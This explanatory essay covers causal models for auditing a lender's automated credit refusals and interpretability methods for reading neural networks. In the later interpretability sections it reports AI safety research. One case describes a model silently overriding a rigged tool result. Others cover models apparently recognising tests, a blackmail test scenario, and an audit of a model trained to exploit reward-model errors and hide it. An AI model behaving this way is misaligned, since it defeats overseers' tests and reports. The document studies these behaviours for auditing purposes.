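The lender's own program is a structural causal model whose equations somebody does know. If the lender kept a complete trace, no unobserved factor remains to be inferred. Rerunning the program with the translator's true debts, which reverses the refusal, therefore gives an exact counterfactual about the software. The same is true of rerunning a neural network on a changed input. (Researchers use the same operation on a network's internal parts.)

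The model's figure of €300 per client is an estimate, and other equations fit the translator's file equally well. If her extra income comes from charging every client more, the equation might be income = clients × (300 + U₂). Then U₂ is about 33, and eleven clients would bring in €3,667. If she already works full time, new clients would displace old ones, her income would stay at €3,000 and the lender would still refuse her. Her bank statements don't show which of these possibilities is true.

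It is harder still to determine whether she would have repaid, because the lender never gave her the loan. A lender could approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay. That would reveal the average repayment rate among such applicants, but not whether she would have repaid.

Some questions require both a causal model of the world and the decision program. To answer "Would two more clients have got me the loan?", an auditor uses the model to work out what the bank statements would have contained, then reruns the program on those statements. An auditor who reports only the final "yes" hides that the answer rests partly on assumptions about what the statements would have contained.

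### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

Suppose a lender tosses a fair coin for each borrower to decide whether to send payment reminders (X = 1) or not (X = 0). Y = 1 if the borrower repays. U is a hidden trait that is independent of the coin and equally likely to be 0 or 1. In model A, Y = U, so reminders make no difference. In model B, Y = X xor U, which is 1 when X and U differ. Borrowers with U = 0 then repay only if they get reminders, and borrowers with U = 1 repay only if they don't.

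| U | X | Y in model A | Y in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each row has a probability of 1/4, so in both models each of the four combinations of X and Y appears in a quarter of the records. Experiments also give identical results. In either model, half of the borrowers repay whether the lender sends reminders to everyone or to no one.

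A borrower who got no reminders and defaulted has X = 0 and Y = 0, so her U must be 0 in both models. With a reminder, she would still have defaulted in model A but would have repaid in model B. No number of records or trials of this kind can show which model is true. Bareinboim and colleagues use an equivalent pair of models for a patient who took a treatment and died, where one model implies that the treatment killed the patient and the other that it made no difference.

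They also prove, in their Causal Hierarchy Theorem, that this is the normal situation. For almost every model with finitely many variables and values and no causal loops, observations do not determine the answers to all questions about interventions, and experiments do not determine the answers to all counterfactual questions. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being one. One exception is a model in which Y always equals X, where experiments determine the answers to all counterfactual questions.

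Causal inference is still possible under the theorem, but it requires added assumptions. If the lender can assume that reminders never cause anyone to default, that rules out model B, and a trial showing no average effect proves that reminders help nobody. But this assumption is a claim about individuals, and the trial cannot confirm it.

A less severe problem is that data may not show which way the arrows point. Suppose three yes-or-no facts are correlated: having few clients, irregular income and missed repayments. Few clients may make income irregular, which leads to missed repayments. Or missed repayments may lead a bank to block the account, which disrupts incoming payments and drives clients away. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with this structure in which both chains produce exactly the same observational data. If each fact matches the previous one in the chain 90% of the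 time, forcing someone to have few clients gives an 82% chance of missed repayments in the first chain and a 50% chance in the second. An experiment on the number of clients would show which graph is right. A lender with only past records can't tell, and might advise applicants to find clients when this would do nothing for their repayments.

### Tests for discrimination

If the translator suspects that the lender disadvantages women, an auditor could change only the sex recorded in her file and rerun the program. The result will be the same, because the network does not receive sex as an input. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) contrasts this all-else-equal change with one that also alters whatever the protected attribute influences. For example, the translator may have earned nothing in August and December because she was caring for her father, and the auditor's causal model may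 imply that as a man she would have worked both months. The changed file would then show twelve paid months, the network would output "yes" and the lender would not refuse.

Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires the second kind of change to make no difference. In the translator's case, the condition is

P(refusal, had she been a man | her file) = P(refusal | her file)

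The calculation follows the same three steps as before, with sex as the cause to change. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025), which also uses a loan example, explains that a formal method is necessary because sex influences other features directly and indirectly, so changing only the label for sex does not describe the person as she would have been had her sex been different.

A single verdict may be too coarse, because people may object to some causal paths and accept others. Path-specific tests separate the paths by combining two imagined situations. For the direct effect, the auditor asks what the lender would decide if it treated the translator as a man but her file stayed the same. For the indirect effect, the lender still treats her as a woman, but her file changes to what it would have been if she were a man. Here the direct effect is zero, and the entire difference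 comes through the months without income. The translator can object that care work is a poor reason to refuse credit, even if the lender defends its decision by saying that those months predict default. *FairPFN* (2025) describes a framework by Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim that measures direct effects, indirect effects and spurious effects, which arise from common causes. The framework relates these effects to the American legal doctrines of disparate treatment and disparate impact.

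These tests are only as good as the causal model behind them. The two coin models would lead to opposite verdicts about the same person, and even with an agreed graph, the auditor has to estimate the unobserved factors. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025) acknowledges that, because of errors in this step, the generated counterfactuals may not match the graph. Plečko and Bareinboim's framework partly addresses the dependence on a correct model by sorting variables into a few broad groups instead of requiring a complete model. An auditor can also repeat a test under several plausible models and report whether the verdict changes. Both approaches work better for average effects on women than for a finding about one woman, which depends most on untestable assumptions.

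### Whether race or sex can be a cause

A different objection is that race and sex are the wrong sort of thing to put in a causal model at all. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, set out the argument for race:

1. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if her race causes worse treatment.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if an intervention can change race alone, so that its effects can be traced to it.
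3. Race is socially constructed. It consists partly of social norms about names, education, work and neighbourhoods, so nobody can change it alone.
4. Causal models therefore cannot represent racial discrimination.

This argument matters because standard ways of detecting discrimination rely on its first premise. In a 2004 experiment, researchers sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. In 2020 the US Supreme Court described the test for discrimination "because of" sex as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. Critics such as Issa Kohler-Hausmann and Lily Hu respond that a degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution, has a different social meaning on a white applicant's résumé, so changing only the applicant's race does not really keep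 the rest of the file the same.

Earlier defenders of causal models replaced race with something easier to vary, such as an employer's perception of race, or signals like names. Mossé and colleagues think this concedes too much. They compare race with the colour red. If a bird pecks at anything red, one can truthfully say that it pecked a crimson object because the object was red, or because it was crimson. The two explanations describe the same colour at different levels, and nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its exact shade. Likewise, changing race always changes some of the features that make it up. On this view, one should expect that a higher-level description like race cannot be changed "alone", and this does not prevent race from being a cause.

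Their answer preserves the causal claim but doesn't settle which features an auditor should vary. They accept that this choice takes a moral judgment, and that different choices can lead to different verdicts about whether discrimination occurred. When auditing a lender's software, an auditor can easily change the names on bank statements to see whether names affect the output. The auditor must also decide whether to change neighbourhood or gaps in employment, and should record that decision in the audit so others can dispute it.

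### Advice on what to change

Algorithmic recourse is advice on how a person could reverse an unfavourable automated decision. A program can search for the easiest route:

minimise cost(action), provided that the lender approves the file that results from the action

A causal model determines what the resulting file contains. Without one, the program treats every entry as separately adjustable. It would count "find two more clients" and "earn €600 more a month" as two efforts, although in the model above the new clients produce the extra income. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) cites proofs that ignoring such causal links can make the advice ineffective or make it take more effort than necessary.

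Advice that reverses a decision may not make the applicant a better borrower. The translator could move money between her own accounts so that her statements show regular incoming payments. The network might then output "yes", even though she would be no more able to repay. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) proposes designing the decision model and the advice together, and finds that causal advice substantially reduces the incentive for such gaming. Gaming can also hurt applicants, because the advice may stop working if many of them follow it and the lender retrains its model on the new files. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) therefore urges lenders to recommend only changes that improve an applicant's actual qualification. Identifying those changes requires causal knowledge, which the paper acknowledges is rarely complete.

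The translator's circumstances may also change before she applies again. A counterfactual keeps her unobserved factors fixed, so U₂ stays at 300. But if her well-paid patent work ended, U₂ would fall to 0. With eleven clients she would then earn €3,300, and the lender would refuse her again even though she had followed all its advice. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, model the second application as a new decision about the same person, in which some hidden factors persist and others are drawn again. A lender with records of people before and after they acted on advice can test this model and, if the model fails, estimate the effects directly from the records. Those records also give an auditor the most direct evidence of whether the lender's advice works.

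### Which fact was responsible

Lawyers often test for causation by asking whether the harm would have occurred "but for" the defendant's act. The outdated debt register passes this test as a cause of the translator's refusal, since a correct figure would have prevented it. The test gives odd results when there is a backup cause. Suppose the lender also has a rule, R5, to refuse any self-employed applicant who asks for more than €20,000, and the translator asked for €25,000. The engine applied the debt rule, R3, first and stopped. If the debt figure had been correct, she would have been refused under R5 instead, so the wrong figure fails the but-for test even though it produced the refusal.

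Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual cause" for such cases. In the version that Halpern published in 2015, a fact is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. The fact and the outcome both occurred.
2. There are other variables, possibly none, such that if they are held at the values they actually had, changing the fact would have prevented the outcome.
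3. No smaller part of the fact is enough to meet the second condition.

R5 did not apply, so the auditor may hold it at "not applied". If the debt figure is then corrected, no rule leads to a refusal, so the wrong figure is an actual cause. The loan amount is not an actual cause, because R3 leads to a refusal whatever amount the translator asks for. If the engine had applied both rules at once, the debt figure and the amount would have been a cause only together. Hana Chockler and Halpern measure responsibility as 1 ÷ (k + 1), where k is the number of other facts that would have to change before this one became decisive, so each would have a responsibility of 1/2. In either case, the translator has good reason to complain about the debt figure, but correcting it would not get her the loan.

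Critics point out that the verdict depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the model omits whether R5 actually applied, the debt figure is no longer a cause by itself. This problem is manageable for a rule engine, because the trace records which rules applied and in what order, so two auditors have little room to choose different variables. It is much more serious when the possible causes include people, because no log records whether a loan officer would have noticed the expired loan if the lender had allowed more than four seconds per file.

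Courts may also want to know the probability that one event was necessary for another. Bareinboim and colleagues define the probability of necessity as the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the exposure, given that both did occur. For the borrower who defaulted without a reminder, the probability that the missing reminder was necessary for the default is 0 in model A and 1 in model B. An expert who quotes a single figure between 0 and 1 has relied on further assumptions, and the other side should ask what those assumptions were.

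### How well programs recover causal graphs

All these uses need a causal graph of the world. Experts can draw one, or a causal discovery method can infer the arrows from data. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 such methods on simulated systems with known graphs, and on real datasets for which other researchers had published graphs. The table gives F1 scores for two of the methods, both neural networks pretrained on many causal systems. A score of 1 means that a method found every arrow and added no false ones.

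| Method | Randomly generated systems | Realistic processes, including credit | Scientific formulas | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

These scores come from observational data, without experiments. FoundCause scored highest on all three kinds of simulation, where a crude control that puts the variables in random order scored between 0.20 and 0.28. On real data, CDFM had the highest average score, 0.39. The published graphs may contain mistakes, which could account for part of the drop. More data would not have helped much. On simulated systems with thirty variables, ten times as many rows raised FoundCause's score only from 0.64 to 0.66.

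Financial data seem to be particularly difficult. In *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026) followed 2,901 American companies over 31 quarters. Annotators had judged which of 71 kinds of corporate action directly affect which of 11 items in a company's accounts. For a given item, a simple correlation over time ranked an action judged to have a direct effect above one that was not in 64% of comparisons. The best causal discovery method did so in 58%, even though the researchers had used the annotators' answers to choose each method's settings. Guessing would give 50%. One reason for the poor results is that 40 of the 71 actions were too rare for a reliable test of small effects. The annotators' judgments were also shaky, since they were unanimous on only 95 of the 222 direct effects.

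Language models can instead propose the arrows in a causal graph from what they have read about a subject. Patel, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference*, report that GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect on the Asia network, a classic graph of eight variables about lung disease. Weaker models claimed too many links, such as a direct arrow from smoking to breathlessness that bypassed the diseases in between. But Asia is a poor test because models may have memorized it. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) describes how a small GPT-5 model, given only the network's name, recited almost the whole graph. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, compared results on Asia with results on a graph about Alzheimer's disease that experts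 had published after the model's training data ended. The F1 score fell from 0.93 on Asia to 0.54 on the Alzheimer's graph. The study used models of the GPT-4 generation, and newer ones may do better on unfamiliar graphs.

Combining statistical methods with language models works better than relying on either alone. Kitson and Constantinou (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, tested this on 26 published networks, disguising the variables' names to make it harder for the language models to recite the networks from memory. Statistical methods found 80% of the true links and got the direction of 77% of those right. Three inexpensive language models together found only 60% but got 96% of the directions right. An equal mixture beat the better of the two sources on 22 networks, and the average gain in F1 across all 26 was 0.056. The statistical methods had clean data simulated from the networks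 themselves, so they would probably do worse on a lender's records.

A model that predicts well can still have the wrong causal graph. In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 measurements from an imaginary laboratory with randomly generated equations, which it could not have memorised. With six variables and no experiments, it predicted the target correctly in 92% of cases, but its graphs had an F1 score of 0.47. When it could also choose and run experiments, the graph score rose to 0.80, but correct predictions fell to 80%. A lender's good record at predicting defaults is therefore weak evidence that its advice to applicants rests on the right causes.

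### Hidden common causes

Even a carefully drawn causal graph may omit a common cause that nobody measured. Suppose the default rate is 4% among borrowers who repay by standing order and 10% among other borrowers, and the lender advises applicants to set up a standing order. People who are careful with money may be both more likely to use standing orders and less likely to default, so the advice might not prevent any defaults.

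Sensitivity analysis asks how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to change the conclusion. In the simplest version, the factor has the same effect on default in both groups, and

false part of the gap = (effect of the factor on default) × (difference in how common it is in the two groups)

If careful people are 15 percentage points less likely to default, carefulness would have to be 40 points more common among users of standing orders to explain the entire 6-point gap in default rates, since 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.06. If careful people are only 8 points less likely to default, it would have to be 75 points more common, which is hard to believe. An auditor can't observe carefulness but can judge whether such numbers are plausible.

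Comparing a hidden common cause with a measured factor helps show how strong the hidden cause would have to be to explain an association. Jonnalagedda and colleagues found many associations between corporate actions and accounts where the annotators saw no direct effect. A hidden common cause would have to be 11 times as strong as company size to explain them, so a single overlooked factor is an unlikely explanation. The lender could make the same comparison with a factor it records, such as earlier missed payments. If a hidden factor only half as strong as missed payments could account for the whole apparent benefit of standing orders, the lender should run a trial before it gives the advice to anyone else. A reassuring result would rule out only hidden common causes up to the calculated strength. It would not reveal an arrow drawn in the wrong direction, as would be the case if borrowers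 were cancelling their standing orders because they could no longer pay.

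## What can be read from inside a large neural network

An auditor who has the lender's network can experiment on it as freely as on the debt rule. The auditor can read every number the network computes between the bank statements and "stable income = no", change any of them, and rerun the rest of the computation. However, nobody has labelled which numbers represent irregular payments and which represent the layout of the page.

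Mechanistic interpretability tries to supply that translation by studying a network's internal parts and how they produce its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. If the translation succeeded, an auditor could tell when a refusal was based on the layout, even if the file also contained good grounds for refusing.

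### Activations and superposition

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The model's weights are the same for every applicant, but the activations depend on the applicant's file. A model with 50 layers that reads 10,000 tokens of bank statements produces 500,000 activations for one applicant, each with perhaps several thousand numbers.

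These numbers would be easy to read if each one stood for one thing. Researchers have long known of single neurons that track quotation marks or brackets, but many others respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A network can store more features than it has neurons if it gives each feature a direction, meaning a pattern across several neurons. Two neurons can hold three features like this:

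| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular pay | 1 | 0 |
| Overdraft | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Foreign client | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a feature, one multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the feature's row and adds the results. If only irregular pay is present, the activation is (1, 0), and the reading is 1 for irregular pay and −0.5 for each of the other two features. The network can treat negative readings as "absent". If irregular pay and an overdraft are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the reading for each is 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well only if features seldom occur together. It also makes single neurons ambiguous, since a value of −0.5 in neuron 1 could come equally from an overdraft or a foreign client.

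### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. Researchers collect a very large number of activations h and train a small network to turn each one into a much longer list f, and f back into an approximation ĥ of the original:

f = max(0, Wh + b)

ĥ = Vf + c

Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

The first term rewards an accurate copy. The second penalizes every active entry, so most entries end up at zero. A person or a language model then reads the texts in which a given entry was largest and labels the entry, for example "overdraft". Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 the method worked on models with billions of weights.

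A feature's label is a guess from examples, so it can be wrong in the same way as a badly grounded concept. A feature labeled "irregular income" may respond to the month of August. Barez and colleagues list further problems, such as features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when researchers repeat the training with a different random seed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and expected classifiers built from their features to handle unfamiliar data better. The classifiers mostly did not, though the team still found sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

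### Probes, patching and circuits

A probe tests whether a network's activations contain a particular piece of information, such as which bank issued a set of statements. The auditor collects activations from files where the bank is known and fits a simple classifier to them, usually a weighted sum. If the classifier identifies the right bank on new files, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it in its answer. Any network that reads bank statements probably encodes their layout, at least to find the dates, and the layout can reveal the bank.

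Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information:

1. Run the network on the translator's statements, which gives "no".
2. Put the same transactions into another bank's layout and run the network again. Suppose this gives "yes".
3. Repeat the first run, but replace one activation with its counterpart from the second.
4. If the answer changes to "yes", that activation carries the difference between the two layouts.

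The first two steps alone prove that the layout changed the decision, without access to the network's insides. Repeating the patching for other layers and tokens shows where the layout has its effect, which matters more to an engineer who has to repair the network than to the translator.

A circuit is a part of a network said to carry out a particular behaviour. In the standard example, GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a few dozen attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, some suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the end. Programs can now search for circuits. They treat the model as a graph, estimate how much switching off each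 connection changes the output, keep the connections that matter most, and check how well these reproduce the behaviour on their own.

### Turning activations into text

All of these methods leave an expert to interpret their output. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a method from Anthropic that produces readable English. It starts with three copies of a language model. The first stays as it is and supplies the activations. The second, the verbalizer, receives one activation h and writes a description z. The third, the reconstructor, reads only z and tries to recover h. Training minimises the average of

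‖h − reconstruction from z‖²

Each training round samples several descriptions of an activation and makes the verbalizer more likely to produce those that led to better reconstructions. The reconstructor is trained on the same descriptions. Researchers measure progress by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation and 1 if it recovers every activation perfectly. The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8.

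This objective does not require the text to be readable. Before the main training, the researchers therefore trained both copies on summaries of many text passages, in which Claude Opus 4.5 described what a model reading them might be processing. In some early runs without this preparation, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving.

The descriptions have helped in real investigations. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. Researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the responses in the original language, and they later found such examples. In another case, the model was told to use a calculation tool that researchers had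 rigged to return 492 instead of 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and a separate analysis based on sparse autoencoder features supported this.

Researchers can also edit a description, reconstruct an activation from both the original and the edited version, and add the difference between the two activations to the running model. When they changed a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", the model's couplet ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. At least some of the description therefore corresponds to something that affects the output.

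### What the descriptions revealed in safety audits

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In one test of destructive behaviour while coding, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs in 16% of transcripts that Claude was treating the situation as a test, though it never wrote this. The figure was 26% on a common coding benchmark and below 1% in ordinary conversations. Nobody can directly observe whether a model thinks it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they pushed the model's activations towards a "this is a test" pattern and fell when they pushed them away from it. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same in every one.

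These percentages are useful only for comparisons. The researchers sampled fifty tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any one description mentioned a test. In a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions revealed less awareness of being tested than the model's own text did, apparently because the fifty tokens often missed the relevant passage.

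The most demanding test was an audit of a model with a planted objective. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about 52 errors in the scoring systems used to train language models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and conceal this. An AI agent had to find the objective that explained the model's various odd behaviors. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. Agents without these descriptions succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

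The objective could be read from inside the model, but more than five audits in six still missed it. The researchers had also helped the agents by choosing a layer where earlier work had located the relevant feature. Descriptions from a later layer did not mention the scoring errors as such, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. When the agents could search the documents used in the model's first stage of training, the search worked well by itself and the descriptions added nothing. A lender's auditor may therefore learn more from the training data than from such descriptions, if the lender provides it.

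### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The descriptions contain many false statements. In the poem example, one quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined the four versions that Anthropic had released for open models. They used a language model to split each description into claims and compare them with the source text. The text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. One description gave a performer's real name as "Kristopher Ellis", among other inventions, when the name in the source was Di'Jonn Grizzell.

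The same descriptions were still informative enough for a second model, which saw only the description, to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims are usually close to the subject, such as naming the wrong king from the right dynasty. Claims are more reliable when they concern general themes rather than details, or when they recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

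Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same with more training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the descriptions became less reliable and worse written as reconstruction improved.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give the underlying reason. A good reconstruction proves that a text contains enough information to identify the activation, but the text can still describe it incorrectly. If the verbalizer always swapped the terms "salaried employee" and "freelancer", the reconstructor would learn this code and still recover every activation. The network that misread handwritten digits but always got their sums right had the same defect, since its training also rewarded only the final result. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes similar cases, in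 which the reconstruction depends on a particular wording even though that wording is false.

Anthropic tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Each change made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the information lies mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words, not in a code based on spelling or word order. These tests would not expose the swapped labels, because a label such as "salaried employee" keeps its meaning when translated.

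Deleting claims one at a time is a weak check on whether they are true. Removing a true claim damages the reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, but not reliably enough to judge a single claim. Lek and colleagues propose a training signal based on the whole range of activations that would fit a description, instead of one best guess. In their tests, this signal slowed the growth of false claims and kept most of the gain in information, but they acknowledge that it may still reward unsupported wording.

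Researchers have checked claims that can be compared with the text, such as "the text mentions a white jacket". But an auditor needs claims about how the model is using the text, such as "the model is treating the gap in August as a sign of risk", and nobody can check these the same way. The high error rate for the checkable claims is a good reason to distrust the others, although it does not measure how often they are wrong.

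### Incomplete explanations and large models

A description that explains 70% of the variance in an activation does not necessarily explain 70% of the decision. Variance measures how much the activation's values differ between texts. Much of that difference may reflect grammar or topic, while a small remainder determines whether the answer is "yes" or "no". Some of the unexplained 30% may also be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model may be unable to describe hidden triggers that someone has trained into it, even though other methods can detect them.

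Size is a separate obstacle, because a method that fully explains a small model may need too much computation for a large one. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, and its developers consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The auditor must therefore choose which parts to examine, and may choose wrongly. Training the autoencoder also takes a lot of computation. For one open model with 27 billion weights, the main stage took a day and a half on sixteen high-end graphics processors. Circuit searches face a similar problem, since even GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections by one common count.

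### Matching a network to an algorithm

Even a complete explanation need not be the only one. To see why, it helps to state exactly what it means for a network to "run" an algorithm. Suppose an auditor thinks the lender's network works like this:

```
months = number of months with income
stable = yes if months ≥ 11, otherwise no
```

Causal abstraction makes the claim testable. The auditor proposes a map that links part of an activation to the variable "months". The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing the network and then applying the map always gives the same result as applying the map and then making the corresponding change in the algorithm. Mossé and colleagues rely on this relation when they treat race as a higher-level description of the features that make it up.

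Researchers swap values between two cases. The translator has ten months with income and another applicant has twelve. The auditor takes the part of the other applicant's activation that the map assigns to "months" and copies only that part into the translator's run. The algorithm would now output "yes", so the network should too. The share of swaps in which their outputs agree measures how well the algorithm fits the network.

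The definition allows maps of any complexity. Most researchers use linear maps, which match a variable to fixed directions in the activation. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. They also achieved 100% agreement on the task with Mary and John using language models that had random weights and could not do the task.

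A network's activations usually differ for every input, so a flexible map can use them to identify the input, calculate what the algorithm's variables would be, and select new activations that happen to lead to the required output. The map then performs the computation that is attributed to the network. Restricting the map to linear functions prevents this, but it assumes that the network stores its information linearly. An auditor who reports a perfect match between a network and an algorithm therefore also has to report which maps were allowed and why.

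A restricted search can still produce several explanations of a network. Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. They found that different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that different algorithms could fit the same network.

### When two analysts would file different statements

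Annex IV of the EU AI Act asks providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether circuit analysis could support such a document, and specifically whether two competent analysts would file the same statement if they examined the same model with the same software but chose different reasonable settings.

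Mahale used GPT-2 small and the task with Mary and John. To find a circuit, an analyst must choose how to rank connections, how to switch one off, how to measure the damage, how large a circuit to keep, and which example sentences to use. Every option came from published software, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run. One of the seven ranking methods crashed on every attempt, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. Of these, 7,561 yielded a circuit. A fixed program, not a language model, then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers mainly produce the behaviour and how widely it is spread.

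If n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of combinations that gave each statement, and N is their total, the probability that two randomly chosen combinations disagree is

1 − [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] ÷ [N(N − 1)]

The result was 73.2%. The most common statement, with 41.1% of the total, attributed the behaviour to many components in the early layers. The next, with 28.5%, attributed it to a few components in the late layers. In the median pair of circuits, only 4% of the connections that appeared in either circuit appeared in both.

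Some of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes, so Mahale repeated the calculation under stricter conditions.

| What is compared | Pairs of statements that differ |
|---|---|
| All 7,561 combinations | 73.2% |
| Combinations with the same measure of damage | 59.4% |
| Circuits of the same size | 27.5% |
| Circuits of the same size, with statements that name only the layers | 27.1% |
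| Random circuits of the same size | 42.3% |
| Random circuits of the same size, with statements that name only the layers | 38.2% |

The circuits the search finds agree more often than random circuits of equal size, so the search does detect something real. But even under the strictest controls, more than a quarter of pairs place the behaviour in different parts of the model.

The circuits appear to be different mechanisms, not one mechanism described in different words. If they were the same, they should succeed and fail on the same sentences. Two circuits agreed on about 60% of sentences, which is almost exactly what chance would produce given how often each was right. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.015.

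The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale does not claim that the figures hold for larger models. A repeat on a second small model is planned. More than half of the combinations produced no circuit, and the losses were uneven, so one of the four damage measures accounts for 52% of the results instead of a quarter. The statements are also Mahale's own simplification, and a real provider would probably write more detailed ones. Vagueness did not help much here, since 39.5% of pairs still differed in the vaguest version meant for an affected person, which had only two possible statements.

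Mahale suggests that a provider should file a circuit-based statement only if a large enough share of reasonable analysis settings leads to it, such as 80%, 90% or 95%. The most common statement here has a share of 41.1%, which is below all three thresholds. An auditor can ask for this share without deciding which settings are right. A regulator could instead make all analysts agree by prescribing every setting, but that agreement would not be evidence that the circuit is correct.

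### From one mechanism to no other mechanism

Even if the auditor's circuit analysis is stable and correct, and shows that the network counts months with income, it does not establish that the layout of the statements played no part in the refusal. Experiments on the circuit can show that it contributes, but ruling out other contributions requires evidence about the rest of the network.

In GPT-2 small, for example, Wang and colleagues switched off the attention heads that copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence, and other heads that had contributed little took over much of the job. An analyst who had studied only the normal run would have missed these backups, and one who switched off the main heads and saw little change in the output might have wrongly concluded that those heads did nothing. In the lender's network, a path that depends on layout could likewise stay inactive until an applicant's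 income is hard to judge. Testing more applicants does not prove that no such path exists.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, raised this difficulty in 2025 when he asked how much of a model one would have to understand before ruling out that it deceives its users. One possible answer is to run only the part that people understand. If that part does the job well enough, the rest can do no harm because it is never run. The lender would then in effect have replaced its network with a readable model, as Rudin recommends. This works only if people fully understand the part they keep. A sparse autoencoder's features may not quite match their labels, and the exact sizes of their values can carry information that the labels leave out.

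### Whether internal access helps to predict decisions

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, measured what internal tools add to an audit of decisions similar to the lender's. They trained 720 small language models to answer yes-or-no questions about cases with ten named fields, such as whether to buy a particular car. Each model learned a hidden decision tree that used between one and four of the fields. Some models also learned to explain their true rule, some to give no explanation, and some to confidently explain a false rule based on entirely different fields.

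The auditor was an AI agent that saw a model's answers in ten random cases, wrote down a rule, and used it to predict the model's other answers. In some trials it also received the output of one interpretability tool for the same ten cases. Asking the model for an explanation worked at least as well as any internal tool when the explanation was truthful. When the explanation was missing or false, gradient methods, which measure how much the output responds to small changes in each input field, improved the auditor's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and a method that reads provisional answers at each layer gave no reliable benefit. An automated search for better methods, which ran 78 experiments in about 25 hours, achieved only slightly more.

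Zhong and colleagues think the unsuccessful tools mostly revealed the contents of the file rather than the factors that decided the answer. In the lender's case, such a tool would show that the network had registered nine clients, an overdraft and the bank's name, but not which of these affected the answer.

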